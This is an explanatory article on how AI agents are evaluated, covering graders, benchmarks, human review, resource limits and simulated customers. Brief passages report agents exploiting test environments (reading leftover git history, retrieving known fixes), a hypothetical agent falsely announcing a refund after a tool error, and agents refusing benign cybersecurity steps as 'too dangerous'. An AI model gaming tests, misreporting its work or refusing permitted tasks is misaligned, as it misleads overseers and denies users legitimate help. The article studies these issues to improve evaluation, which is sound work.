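# Testing AI agents: evaluation pipelines, automated graders and what their scores measure

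## What a test of an AI agent consists of

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act over several steps with tools. It can query a database, run a program or send an email, then use the result to choose its next step. Companies use agents to fix software, answer customers, gather research and operate ordinary desktop programs. An agent's developers test it with an evaluation, or eval, in which they give it a job in a prepared environment and judge what it does there. Much of this work can be automated. A program sets up the job, starts the agent and scores the result, and no real customers take part.

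### A single answer and a finished job

In the older, single-turn kind of test, a tester sends a language model a prompt, and a person or a program compares the model's answer with the right one. For example, a tester can ask who founded Apple and use a program to search the reply for the founders' names. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes single-turn tests as the main method for earlier language models. The method suited those models because a model without tools can only reply, so there is nothing else to judge.

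An agent gets an instruction, a set of tools and an environment that the tools can change. It may take dozens of steps, each dependent on earlier results, so an early mistake carries through to the end. An agent that misreads an order number at its second step can carry out every later step correctly but on the wrong order. Comparing texts is also little use, because two successful runs may hardly share a sentence. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of customer-service tests, lets the conversation vary from run to run and compares the company's database at the end with the one a correct agent would have left.

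### One refund, step by step

Suppose that an online shop has an agent for refunds. The shop is invented, but its rules are close to those of real tests. Anthropic sketches a refund task in which the agent must verify the customer's identity and refund no more than 100. The retail agent of Yao and colleagues must establish who the customer is, and must get an explicit yes before it changes an order. The shop's policy tells its agent to:

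- verify the caller's identity, by email address or by name and postal code, before discussing an order;
- look up the order and check that it has arrived;
- state the amount and the payment method, and wait for the customer to agree;
- refund at most $100, and hand anything larger to a member of staff.

The agent has five tools for this: `verify_identity`, `get_order`, `process_refund`, `send_confirmation` and `transfer_to_human`.

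In one of the shop's tests, a customer named Maria Lind wants a refund for order 4417, a $64 kettle that arrived cracked. A program first resets the test database, discarding whatever earlier runs left behind and loading a fresh copy with Lind's account, the order and an empty table of refunds. The program then gives the agent the policy, the descriptions of the tools and the customer's first message. A second language model writes that message and plays Lind throughout, using a short script that the agent cannot see. Yao and colleagues simulate their customers this way, and word each script so that the policy and the customer's wishes allow only one correct final database.

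The agent asks for an email address, and the simulated customer gives one. The model then writes a request to call `verify_identity` with that address, and the software around the model runs the call and returns a match. The model next calls `get_order`, which returns the price, the delivery date and the card that Lind paid with. Since $64 is under the limit, the agent offers to refund it to that card. The customer agrees, and the agent calls `process_refund`, which adds a row to the refunds table: order 4417, $64.00, original card, status "processed". The agent sends the confirmation and writes "your refund has been issued", and the conversation ends.

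The program now saves the messages and tool calls, copies the database and runs two checks. The first tests whether the refunds table contains exactly one row, with the right order, amount and card. The second tests whether an identity check succeeded before the refund. Both succeed, so the program records a 1, for a pass.

The closing sentence does not prove that the row is in the table, although the two normally occur together. If `process_refund` had returned an error because the card had expired, the model could still have written its closing sentence. The customer would then have read the same words, but the refunds table would be empty. Checking the table is not always enough either, because other runs can go wrong in ways that do not show up there.

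| What happened in the run | Closing message | Refunds table | Right verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent followed the policy | "Your refund has been issued" | One row, $64.00 | Pass |
| The refund tool returned an error | "Your refund has been issued" | Empty | Fail |
| The agent skipped the identity check | "Your refund has been issued" | One row, $64.00 | Fail |
| The agent hit its step limit just after the refund | None | One row, $64.00 | Depends on whether the task requires a reply |

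Checking only the closing message will pass the run with the empty table, and checking only the table will pass the run in which any caller could have obtained a refund on Lind's order. Yao and colleagues acknowledge the second problem in their own scoring, since an agent might issue a return without the customer's explicit consent, against the policy, and still leave the database correct. A false pass is a verdict that accepts a failed run, and a false fail is one that rejects a successful run.

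### Names for the parts

Agent testing takes its terms from software testing and machine learning, and people use them inconsistently. Anthropic gives a set of definitions, and Wolfe's independent guide, *Agent Evaluation*, uses largely the same ones.

A *task* is one test case, with an instruction, a starting environment and a rule for success. Harbor, a program for running agent tests, stores each task as a directory of files that holds the instruction, the environment and a test script, which must write out a number as the score. A *trial* is one attempt at a task by an agent. A language model's output varies from one run to the next, so testers often run several trials of the same task. They may then report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds, or pass^k, the probability that all k do.

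The *transcript* is the full record of a trial, including its messages, tool calls and tool results, which some developers call a trace or trajectory. The *outcome* is the state of the environment when the trial ends. In the run with the expired card, the transcript contains the false announcement and the earlier error that contradicts it, and the outcome is an empty refunds table. Anthropic makes the same distinction using a flight-booking agent. The agent's last message may say that a flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

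Two different pieces of software are called a harness. The *agent harness*, or scaffold, is the software around the model: its prompts, tools, control loop and memory. It can be small. The basic one for τ-bench, which Wolfe reprints, sends the model the policy, the tool definitions and the conversation so far. If the model calls a tool, the loop runs it and adds the result to the conversation. Otherwise, the loop passes the model's text to the simulated customer. This repeats until the conversation ends or the agent has taken thirty actions.

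The *evaluation harness* is the program that reset the shop's database, started the agent, saved the records and ran the checks. It also adds up the results over many tasks. The shop deploys the agent harness with its refund agent, but not the evaluation harness.

A test score therefore measures a model and an agent harness together. The same model may do well with one set of tools and badly with another, and a developer cannot tell from the score alone whether to fix the model or the harness. The maintainers of SWE-bench, a collection of programming tasks, publish results for whole systems of any design. They also run every model in the same minimal harness, which provides only a command line, so that people can compare the models themselves.

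A *reference solution* is a known correct solution to a task. For Lind's refund, it is four tool calls that verify her identity, fetch order 4417, refund $64 to the original card and send the confirmation. Before any agent attempts the task, the tester runs these calls on a fresh database and then runs the checks. If the checks reject the result, the task or the checks are faulty, and an agent's failure on the task would not be evidence that the agent did anything wrong.

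Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) automated this step in *τ²-Bench*, a successor to τ-bench. They built each new telephone-support task from functions that create a problem, functions that repair it and assertions about the final state. A program then confirmed that the complete repair satisfied the assertions and that the task remained unsolved until the last repair function had run. The second condition catches assertions that would accept an incomplete repair.

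A reference solution shows one way to complete a task, but Anthropic warns that agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not anticipate.

### Code, models and people as graders

A *grader* is whatever scores some aspect of a trial, and one task can have several. The refund agent could use all three kinds.

Code can query the refunds table, read the amount in the call to `process_refund`, or count the turns in the conversation (Anthropic sets a maximum of ten in its sketch). Such checks are fast and cheap, and they always return the same verdict for the same record. But a check that requires one exact wording or order of steps will reject a good trial that differs from it.

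A language model can grade qualities that code handles badly. In Anthropic's sketch, an *LLM judge* (a language model used as a grader) assesses whether the agent showed empathy for a frustrated customer, explained the resolution clearly, and based its statements on the policy text it had fetched. These verdicts cost more than code-based checks and can change when the judge grades the same transcript again. Developers also have to compare them with human verdicts before relying heavily on them.

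People are the third kind of grader. A support manager who reads fifty refund conversations will notice things that nobody wrote a check for, but reading them takes a good part of a day. Wolfe treats human judgment as the standard for adjusting the LLM judges, but notes that human graders seldom agree with each other until someone has worked hard on their instructions.

The evaluation harness must then combine several verdicts into one score. It can require every grader to pass the trial, or it can weight the verdicts and set a threshold. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several components, because a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately. *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a set of command-line tasks, uses a stricter rule, under which one failed test fails the whole trial. Partial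 credit is more useful to a developer who wants to know where the agent failed. The strict rule better reflects the outcome for Lind, who either has her $64 or does not.

### Capability suites and regression suites

A suite is a collection of tasks chosen for a common purpose. Developers use a *capability suite* to measure improvement, so it contains tasks that the agent still often fails. To detect whether a change has made the agent worse, they use a *regression suite*, which contains tasks that the agent should always pass.

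The shop's regression suite would include the kettle case, a caller who cannot prove their identity, and a $140 order that the agent should pass to a member of staff. In the last two cases the refunds table should stay empty, so an agent that refunds everyone would fail both.

For the capability suite, the shop might use a test customer from Yao and colleagues. Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one, she wants whichever saves more money, but she also wants to know how much each would save. The policy allows only one, so the agent has to notice the conflict, calculate both savings and carry out only the option that saves more.

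A 50% pass rate on a capability suite gives the developers something to work on, but the same rate on a regression suite means the last change broke something serious. Anthropic describes capability tasks that "graduate" into the regression suite once the agent passes them at a high rate. Descript, whose agent edits video, regularly runs separate suites for the two purposes.

### Four public benchmarks

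A benchmark is a suite that its makers share so that different developers can run their agents on the same tasks. Much of the evidence about how well agent tests work comes from four benchmarks.

*SWE-bench Verified* tests whether an agent can repair real software. OpenAI released it with *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). It consists of 500 problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects, left after professional developers screened out reports that were vague or had unfair tests. The agent receives the report and the code but not the tests, and its edit must make the failing tests pass without breaking those that already passed. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark when it published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), but the benchmark remains one of the most closely studied.

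*Terminal-Bench* tests whether an agent can complete technical jobs through a computer's command line, such as building the Linux kernel from source or training a machine-learning model. *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (Merrill and Shaw, 2025) announced the second version and the evaluation harness that runs it. Version 3.0 widened the range of work, and tasks can now require an agent to produce a music score or an engineering drawing. Terminal-Bench has since reached version 4.0.

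*τ-bench* tests whether an agent can serve a simulated customer of a shop or an airline while following a written policy. The score depends on the final state of the database and on whether the agent's replies contained the facts the customer needed.

*τ²-bench* adds technical support for phones, where the customer also has to act. The simulated customer has its own tools for operating a mock phone. The agent cannot switch off airplane mode, for example, so it has to get the customer to do it. Sierra, the company behind both benchmarks, has since extended the series with *τ³-Bench*, which adds live voice conversations and tasks that require an agent to search large collections of company documents.

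## Why checking agents by hand stops working

Most teams first test an agent by using it. A developer at the shop types in a few refund requests, reads the conversations, checks the refunds table and edits the prompt if something went wrong. Anthropic reports that teams get "surprisingly far" this way. It stops working once the agent has many users and the developers keep changing it. When users complain that the agent has got worse, the developers can only check by reading conversations one by one.

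### Errors compound

Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to finish a job and gets each step right 95% of the time. If errors at different steps are independent and the agent never recovers from one, the probability of a fully correct run is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. *Evaluating AI Agents in Production*, a practitioner's guide, uses this calculation to explain how an agent can do well in isolated checks and still fail most full runs. To succeed in 90% of runs, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.5% of the time. A developer trying out one step by hand would struggle to tell 95% from 99.5%, because even at 95% a dozen tries will all succeed more than half the time.

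The 36% figure is an illustration, not a forecast, because both assumptions are rough. An agent that repaired half of its errors would succeed in about 60% of runs, and if errors cluster in a few hard tasks, more of the other runs will have no errors.

Some early errors survive to the end of very long runs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failed runs from coding, web, travel-planning and other tasks. Graduate students marked the earliest decisive error in each run that the agent never repaired. The runs averaged 156 recorded steps, and the error came a median of 48 steps before the end. In one run, an agent planning a trip recorded nightly prices for lodgings as the totals for two nights. A later check corrected a separate mistake in the food and activities budget but left the lodging total wrong. A person checking a failed run may therefore have to read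 back dozens of steps from the wrong result to find its cause. The collection contains only failed runs, so it doesn't measure how often agents recover from errors.

### Transcripts take a long time to read

The transcript of Maria Lind's refund takes a few minutes to read, but many transcripts are far longer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes an exercise in which agents based on nine models attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks. The exercise produced 6,390 transcripts, many as long as a novel.

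A suite of 200 tasks with five trials of each would produce 1,000 transcripts, and five trials may still be too few to detect a small decline. At 10 minutes per transcript, one person would need about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks, to read them all.

These figures are assumed, but several research teams have measured how long people take to label agent transcripts. Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, had reviewers look for invented facts, skipped steps and similar faults in the work of industrial-maintenance agents. Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Counsel*, had three experienced data scientists check only the errors that an LLM judge had already flagged. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, asked annotators to mark every error in coding and research runs, then put the labels through four rounds of verification. *MAADBench*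 (2026) compares the labor that several such projects required. One of them, Who&When, took 84.3 person-hours to label 184 failed runs by teams of agents.

| Source of the figure | What the readers did | Minutes per transcript | Hours for 1,000 transcripts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assumption | Read and judged the run | 10 | 167 |
| Badave and colleagues | Looked for invented facts and skipped steps | 8–12 | 133–200 |
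| Pisupati and colleagues | Checked flagged errors in τ-bench conversations | About 20 | 333 |
| *MAADBench*, on Who&When | Found the agent and step responsible for a failure | About 27 | 458 |
| Deshpande and colleagues | Marked every error in a coding run | 40 | 667 |
| Deshpande and colleagues | The same, with four rounds of verification | About 120 | 2,000 |

Ten minutes is realistic for short runs but too low for most others. These readers recorded what went wrong, and often where, which takes longer than marking a run pass or fail. A person can check in seconds whether Lind's refund is in the table, but code can check that too.

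Labelling entirely by hand can be impractical even for researchers who study agent failure. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 coding runs with more than 63,000 steps, and calls manual annotation alone "prohibitively expensive" at that scale. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, drafted the labels. Two people then read each failed run in full, checked the model's evidence and made the final decisions.

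### Every change calls for another round

The 167 hours of reading evaluate only one configuration, which is a specific combination of model version, prompts, tools, harness code and settings. Suppose the shop edits its prompt so that the agent stops asking customers for details they have already given. The new wording might also lead the agent to skip the identity check when a customer mentions an email address in passing. The developers will probably miss this if they reread only the conversations they meant to improve. But at two changes a week, rereading the whole suite after every change would take more than eight people working full time.

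According to Anthropic, teams without automated tests wait for complaints, reproduce the problem by hand, fix it and hope that nothing else broke. They cannot reliably distinguish a real decline in the agent's performance from ordinary variation between runs.

A new model is the largest change, since it can alter the agent's behaviour at every step. Anthropic says that teams without automated tests face weeks of testing when a stronger model comes out, while teams with them can upgrade in days. In *Evals for subjective, stateful agents*, Zhu and Arasanipalai (2026) describe the system they built at Descript, the video-editing company. For each model change, it replays tasks from real user projects and measures quality, cost, speed and errors in under six hours.

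### Reviewers disagree, and their standards shift

More readers would shorten the wait, but different people do not always reach the same verdict. How often they agree depends on the question.

People agree well on whether an agent finished the job, at least when they have written rules. For *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students used a rubric to judge whether agents operating desktop software had fully completed their tasks. Two students working independently gave the same verdict on 89.2% to 98.6% of runs, depending on the agent. Some of that agreement is chance, because two people who reject nearly every run will mostly agree regardless of what the agent did. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for this (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect), was between 0.77 and 0.88.

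Agreement is much lower on where a run went wrong. When two of Zhang and colleagues' annotators labelled the same failed run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. In *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark for agent safety, three trained annotators matched the final labels in 80% to 88% of cases on the source of the risk and on the harm, but in only 60% to 72% on how the agent had failed.

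Two developers at the shop would therefore probably agree that Lind did not get her money, but they might well disagree about which step caused the failure, and so fix different things.

The reviewers for *Failure as a Process* agreed more closely, with a kappa of 0.78 to 0.94 on the main labels. But both reviewers of a run worked from a model's draft, which may have made their answers more similar.

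A single reader can also be inconsistent, because their criteria can change as they grade. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), by Shankar and colleagues, introduced the term *criteria drift* for this problem. In their study, people used software that proposed criteria and automatic checks, asked them to grade a sample of language model outputs, and chose the checks that best matched their grades. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them work out their criteria. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs a person had seen, so nobody could have written them all down beforehand.

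The study concerned language-model outputs in general, but people who read agent transcripts can have the same problem. Suppose the shop's support manager passes 30 refund conversations in which the agent never mentions how long the money will take to arrive. In the next one, the customer asks when it will arrive and gets a vague answer. The manager decides that a good agent should always give a date, and starts failing conversations that leave it out. If the developers changed the prompt at about that point, the new version will look worse than the old one even if the agent behaves the same as before.

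The manager can regrade the first 30, and careful annotation projects do something similar. Zhang and colleagues had their annotators practise on 100 runs before the main work. They later re-examined all 1,200 runs and removed 60 whose labels were ambiguous or poorly supported. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends having several raters judge any subjective quality, ideally without knowing what result the researchers expect. It also advises researchers who grade their own material to shuffle it first. These steps make the verdicts more reliable, but a second reader alone would raise the shop's total grading time from 167 hours to 333.

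### What developers say happened

Anthropic's guide, published in January 2026, describes three products whose developers added automated tests at different stages. The developers of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, first made quick changes based on feedback from employees and outside users. They later wrote tests for narrow matters, such as whether the agent's answers were concise and how it edited files. Then they added tests for behaviour that was harder to define, such as over-engineering, which means building something more complicated than the job needs.

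At Descript, people first graded the agent's edits by hand, checking whether it avoided breaking things, did what the user had asked and did it well. LLM judges now do most of that grading, using criteria the product team wrote, and people periodically check the judges' verdicts against their own. The team behind Bolt, which builds apps, began working on evaluation when its agent was already widely used. In three months it built a system that runs the agent, analyses the code, has other agents test the finished apps in a browser, and uses LLM judges to check whether the agent followed instructions.

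These are developers' own accounts, and Anthropic chose them for a guide that recommends automated testing. None compares manual and automated testing on the same set of changes, so they show that the teams found switching worthwhile, but not how many faults the automated tests caught. Not every team has switched to automated testing. *Evaluating AI Agents in Production* cites a survey by LangChain, which makes software for building agents. In it, 89% of respondents had some way to observe their agents' runs, but only 52.4% ran tests offline, away from live users.

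### What reading finds that scores miss

A small team with a new agent may do better to read its conversations by hand. At 10 minutes per conversation, reading one run of each of 20 tasks takes a little over three hours, probably less time than building a reliable test system. Early changes also tend to have large effects, so reading a few conversations is often enough to see them.

Reading transcripts remains useful after a team has automated its tests, because a score doesn't show why an agent failed. A pass rate, for example, counts a refusal the same as an inability to do the task. When the AI Security Institute analysed its 6,390 transcripts, it found that one agent had refused the task in 10% of its attempts and that several others often gave up on difficult tasks.

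Dubois and colleagues describe refusals that people noticed but a simple program could not reliably detect. An agent had scored unexpectedly low on a set of cybersecurity tasks, so the researchers read some of the transcripts and found the agent declining key steps as "too dangerous" or stopping halfway. They then searched all the transcripts for words such as "sorry" and "not able". They also had to read transcripts to discover that the models phrased refusals in so many ways that the search missed many of them.

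A good score can mislead as well. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* recounts a talk by Marius Buleandra of Anthropic. Buleandra was testing a newer model as a data analyst, and it beat its predecessor by nine points. Before reporting the gain, Buleandra read the transcripts and saw that the newer model habitually added a LIMIT clause, which caps the number of rows returned, to its database queries, and that this happened to avoid a defect in the harness. After Buleandra fixed the defect, much of the gain disappeared. Arize sells software for inspecting agent runs, and its second-hand account does not identify the defect, so the case is better as an illustration than as evidence of how often this happens.

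### Dividing the work

Programs can take over running every task after every change and applying the same checks, but people still have to decide what counts as success. Anthropic gives this job to those closest to the users, including product managers and sales staff, because they are best placed to do it. The guide also recommends writing tests early, since two engineers can read the same specification and interpret unusual cases differently. At the shop, the support manager should decide whether the agent must give a date for the refund. Writing the rule down before the next round of tests also limits criteria drift.

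People also need to label a sample of runs, partly so developers can check an LLM judge against human verdicts. *Evaluating AI Agents in Production* suggests starting with 30 to 50 real transcripts, taking free-form notes on what went wrong, and then sorting the notes into five or six kinds of failure. It recommends specific names such as "missing identity verification" over vague ones such as "reasoning issue", because developers can turn specific names directly into tests. At 10 minutes each, 50 transcripts take a little over eight hours to review.

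After that, people can concentrate on runs that look odd. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading runs that ended in tool errors or came close to a step limit, since these may point to a faulty tool or task. They also suggest reading successes that took unusually few steps, since the agent may have found an unintended shortcut, and cases where an agent solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. The shop should also read some ordinary passing runs chosen at random, because a refund that went through without an identity check could look normal in every other way.

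## Tasks, test environments and simulated users

A program can rerun every test after every change, but it will also repeat any fault in a task. If the grader requires something that isn't in the instruction, a good agent fails every time, and its pass rate looks like that of a bad one. Developers can introduce faults at every stage of building a task, as they write the instruction, build the environment, set time and memory limits, and run the reference solution before letting an agent try.

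### Writing the instruction

Anthropic advises starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures, which the shop could find in its bug tracker and support queue. The wording should be precise enough that two experts, judging independently, would pass and fail the same attempts. Anything the grader checks should be clear from the instruction. In one example from Terminal-Bench, a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests look for it at one particular path, so an agent can write a correct script and still fail.

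The shop could easily make the same mistake. Suppose its refunds table has a "reason" column and the grader accepts only the word "damaged". The policy doesn't mention the column, so an agent that writes "arrived cracked" fails. The developers can put the required word in the policy or make the grader accept any accurate reason. Changing the policy is easier, but it gives the agent part of the answer.

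A suite also needs tasks in which the agent should not take an action that other tasks require. When Anthropic tested web search in Claude, it included questions that needed a search, such as the weather, and questions that didn't, such as who founded Apple. If every question had needed a search, the test would have rewarded a model that searched for everything.

### Building and resetting the environment

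The environment is everything the agent can read or change during a trial. For the refund agent, that is mostly a database. Coding benchmarks usually use a container, a self-contained package of files and installed programs that the evaluation harness can start afresh for each trial.

If trials share an environment, one can affect the next. Suppose the program fails to reset the shop's database after Maria Lind's refund, so the next trial starts with a refund for order 4417 already in the table. The test requires exactly one correct row, so an agent that verifies Lind's identity and then gives up will pass, while one that issues the refund will fail because it adds a second row.

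In some of Anthropic's own tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history (a record of changes to the code) left behind by earlier trials. Shared state can also lower scores. If earlier trials have used up the machine's memory, the next five may all fail for that one reason, and together they provide little more information about the agent than one failure would.

Starting each test in a fresh environment doesn't help if that environment contains the answer. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, studied this on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks based on real software. It found that in 63% of Opus 4.8 Max's successful solutions, the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. When Cursor sealed the git history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

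Opus lost far fewer points than the 63% figure might suggest, so it could probably solve many of those tasks without looking up the fix. Cursor also imposed both restrictions together, and the internet restriction may have blocked legitimate documentation as well as answers. Even the lower scores are hard to interpret, because OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

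An environment can also go out of date without anyone editing it. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, call this *task drift*. A task that installs the latest version of a package or reads a live web page may stop working when the package or page changes. Removing the dependency or keeping it at one version solves this. Dates can cause the same problem. If the shop refunded orders only within 30 days of delivery, a test order with a fixed delivery date would work for a month. After that, a correct agent would refuse the refund and fail the test. The reset program should calculate the delivery date from the current date.

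### Setting time and memory limits

Evaluation harnesses limit time and computing resources, partly because an agent might otherwise run indefinitely. These limits affect which agents succeed. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that when the company ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on Google's cloud service, its scores did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors.

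The main cause was how Anthropic enforced the memory limits. A container has a guaranteed amount of memory and an equal or higher limit at which the system shuts it down. Anthropic had set both to the figure the benchmark recommends for each task, so a brief spike in memory use could end a trial. The company that provides the leaderboard's containers let them exceed that figure temporarily.

Anthropic then compared six resource settings, using the same Claude model, agent harness and tasks throughout.

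| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success rate, compared with strict limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Up to three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No clear difference |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Extra resources mainly prevented crashes up to about three times the recommended amount, and most of the trials they rescued would have failed anyway. Larger amounts made the tasks easier. One task requires a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model, and some language models begin by installing a large collection of data-science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container crashes before the agent has written any code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory. A single score does not show whether an agent lacks the skill or started with a method that needed too much memory.

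The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times as much memory raised scores by 1.54 points across 227 problems. Anthropic recommends specifying both the guaranteed amount and the shutdown limit, and keeping them close enough that scores at the two levels do not clearly differ. It also advises being sceptical of leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the setups are known to match.

Time limits can have a much larger effect. Buchanan and colleagues ran OpenAI's models in both Codex, OpenAI's own agent harness, and Terminus-2, the standard harness for Terminal-Bench. Under the normal time limits, GPT 5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2. With 32 times as long, that gap closed. For the smaller GPT 5.4 mini, it shrank from 30 points to 5.

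Much of Codex's apparent advantage was therefore speed, which matters if a customer is waiting for a refund but less if the agent works overnight. More than half of the benchmark's failed trials timed out, with the share ranging from 18% for Google's Gemini CLI to 68% for Claude Code. The tests still checked the work left by agents that ran out of time, and 11.8% of those trials passed.

### Running the reference solution, then the agent

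Running the reference solution under the same limits shows whether the environment works and whether the task can be finished in time. Buchanan and colleagues raised limits that had been too tight to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and tests needed, so that a slight slowdown would not make a correct solution fail. Developers should repeat the run regularly, since drift can break a task that worked when they wrote it.

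A reference run can succeed even when the grader also accepts wrong answers. In one Terminal-Bench task, `overfull-hbox`, a fault in building the environment left the tests without the correct answer to compare against, so they accepted some bad outputs. After the repair, the average pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7%. At the shop, developers can check that the grader rejects both an untouched database and one with a refund for the wrong amount.

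The harness should record infrastructure failures separately from failed attempts. Buchanan and colleagues excluded about 27% of trials from their analysis of how agents failed, because problems such as login errors or crashed containers had prevented a meaningful result. Excluding such trials is fair only if the agent didn't cause the problem, because otherwise an agent that repeatedly exhausts its memory would look better than it is. Infrastructure problems can also prevent testers from running a complete benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for two of its models for this reason.

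If capable agents never pass a task across many trials, Anthropic advises suspecting the task before the agents. Results from Terminal-Bench 2.0 support this advice. In Buchanan and colleagues' tests, three of the repaired tasks had average pass rates of 0% before the repairs and 6.7%, 23.3% and 53.3% afterwards.

### What an audit of Terminal-Bench found

Before its release, Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, checks by language models and attempts to cheat its tests. Within months, there were more than 50 open reports from users about faulty tasks. Buchanan and colleagues built a system of agents to help sort through these reports and look for other faults.

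One agent gathers evidence from the task's files, transcripts of earlier runs and public complaints. An auditor agent then uses written criteria to classify any fault and propose a repair. A verifier agent runs the reference solution, challenges the auditor's classification and checks whether the repair addresses the cause. The agents can only propose changes, and the benchmark's maintainers decide which to accept.

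The audit led to repairs in 28 of the 89 tasks, and the maintainers released the repaired benchmark as Terminal-Bench 2.1. Some tasks had more than one fault, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| Fault | Tasks affected | Example | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The instruction and tests disagree | 16 (57%) | The tests require an unchanged database file, but the instruction doesn't say so | State the requirement, or accept any solution that follows the instruction |
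| Task drift | 12 (43%) | A package or web page changes after release | Remove the dependency or fix its version |
| Environment problems | 8 (29%) | The task has too little memory or time | Raise the limit |

An audit by the AI company Z.ai had already identified 11 of the 28 tasks. When an instruction and its tests disagreed, Z.ai changed the instruction to match the tests. The maintainers of version 2.1 more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution, which avoids giving the agent hints.

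Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 combinations of model and agent harness on both versions. Some scores rose by more than 10 points, but the typical gain was smaller. Their fitted line predicts a score of about 64.5% on the new version for an agent that scored 60% on the old one. The two weakest agents scored lower on the new version. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so weak agents had little to gain.

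The agents' overall order barely changed between the two versions (the rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order), although some agents moved by up to three places. The old benchmark was therefore adequate for separating strong agents from weak ones, but unreliable for choosing between close competitors. Five tasks accounted for nearly two thirds of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. On one of them, `polyglot-c-py`, the average pass rate rose from 5% to 80% because the old tests had been rejecting valid solutions.

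The auditors were useful for finding suspect tasks but made many mistakes. Measured against the maintainers' final repairs, they had 57% precision and 71% recall, which corresponds to flagging 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 that were repaired. The auditors also helped choose those repairs, so the figures don't show how well they would find faults independently.

A second trial provides better evidence. The system flagged 14 of 34 tasks from Harbor-Index, a collection drawn from many benchmarks, and people who reviewed all 34 confirmed that 12 of the 14 were faulty. The reviewers also found faults that the system had missed, including an incorrect reference answer and a question with two plausible answers, so maintainers who rely on such a system still need people who know the subject.

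### How a second model plays the customer

The language model that plays Maria Lind can make mistakes too. According to *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026), the τ-bench family of benchmarks gives such a model a private script with the customer's personality, goal, and what the customer does and doesn't know. General rules also require the model to invent nothing and to continue until it has reached its goal. One rule reads: "Wait for the agent to ask for specific information before providing it."

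Lind's script might say that the kettle arrived cracked, that she wants the money back on her card, and that she knows her email address but not the order number. If the simulated customer invents an order number, even a perfect agent may fail. Barres and colleagues call such errors critical, and those that do not prevent success benign. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, checks for several kinds of critical error, such as a simulated customer withholding necessary information or repeating a request that the agent has already fulfilled. If Lind asked for her refund again and the agent issued it again, the table would contain two rows. Perhaps the agent should have noticed, but the script did not include a second request.

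Manual checks of simulated users have found few errors. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), which tests support agents that need to look up information, annotators found critical errors by the simulated customer in 4 of 194 conversations. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), which tests agents that must ask users for help, reviewers judged 4 of 312 replies incorrect. More specific instructions can reduce these errors. In *BizAgentBench* (2026), a simulated user broke the rules on 4 of 50 tasks, for example by approving several steps at once. It broke none after its prompt was revised to specify when to act and when to return control to the agent.

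These checks can miss errors by the simulated customer that make the agent's job easier. Jain and Sandhu used GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks and had seven models play the customer. In 24.4% of successful conversations, the customer had broken its instructions, usually by volunteering information too early. For example, one customer opened with a name and phone number that the agent hadn't yet asked for.

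Early disclosure hardly changed the pass rate, but in successful conversations it saved the agent about one tool call on average. If a customer at the shop gives an email address unprompted, the conversation no longer tests whether the agent would ask for one. The pass rate doesn't reflect this, because the agent still issues the refund correctly. Jain and Sandhu used a language model to judge the customers, and only one person checked a sample of its judgments, so the 24.4% figure is approximate.

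The choice of customer model also affects the agent's score. Across Jain and Sandhu's seven customers, the same agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. In *AppWorld-UL*, an agent scored 39.2 with GPT-4.1 as the user and 44.5 with GPT-5. Developers who change the customer model between tests of two versions of their agent can therefore mistake its effect for an improvement or decline in the agent. They should keep the customer model fixed and record its version along with those of the other parts.

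### Simulated customers compared with people

Using the same model to play the customer in every test makes scores comparable, but it does not show how well the agent would do with people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models, reaching up to 77.8%.

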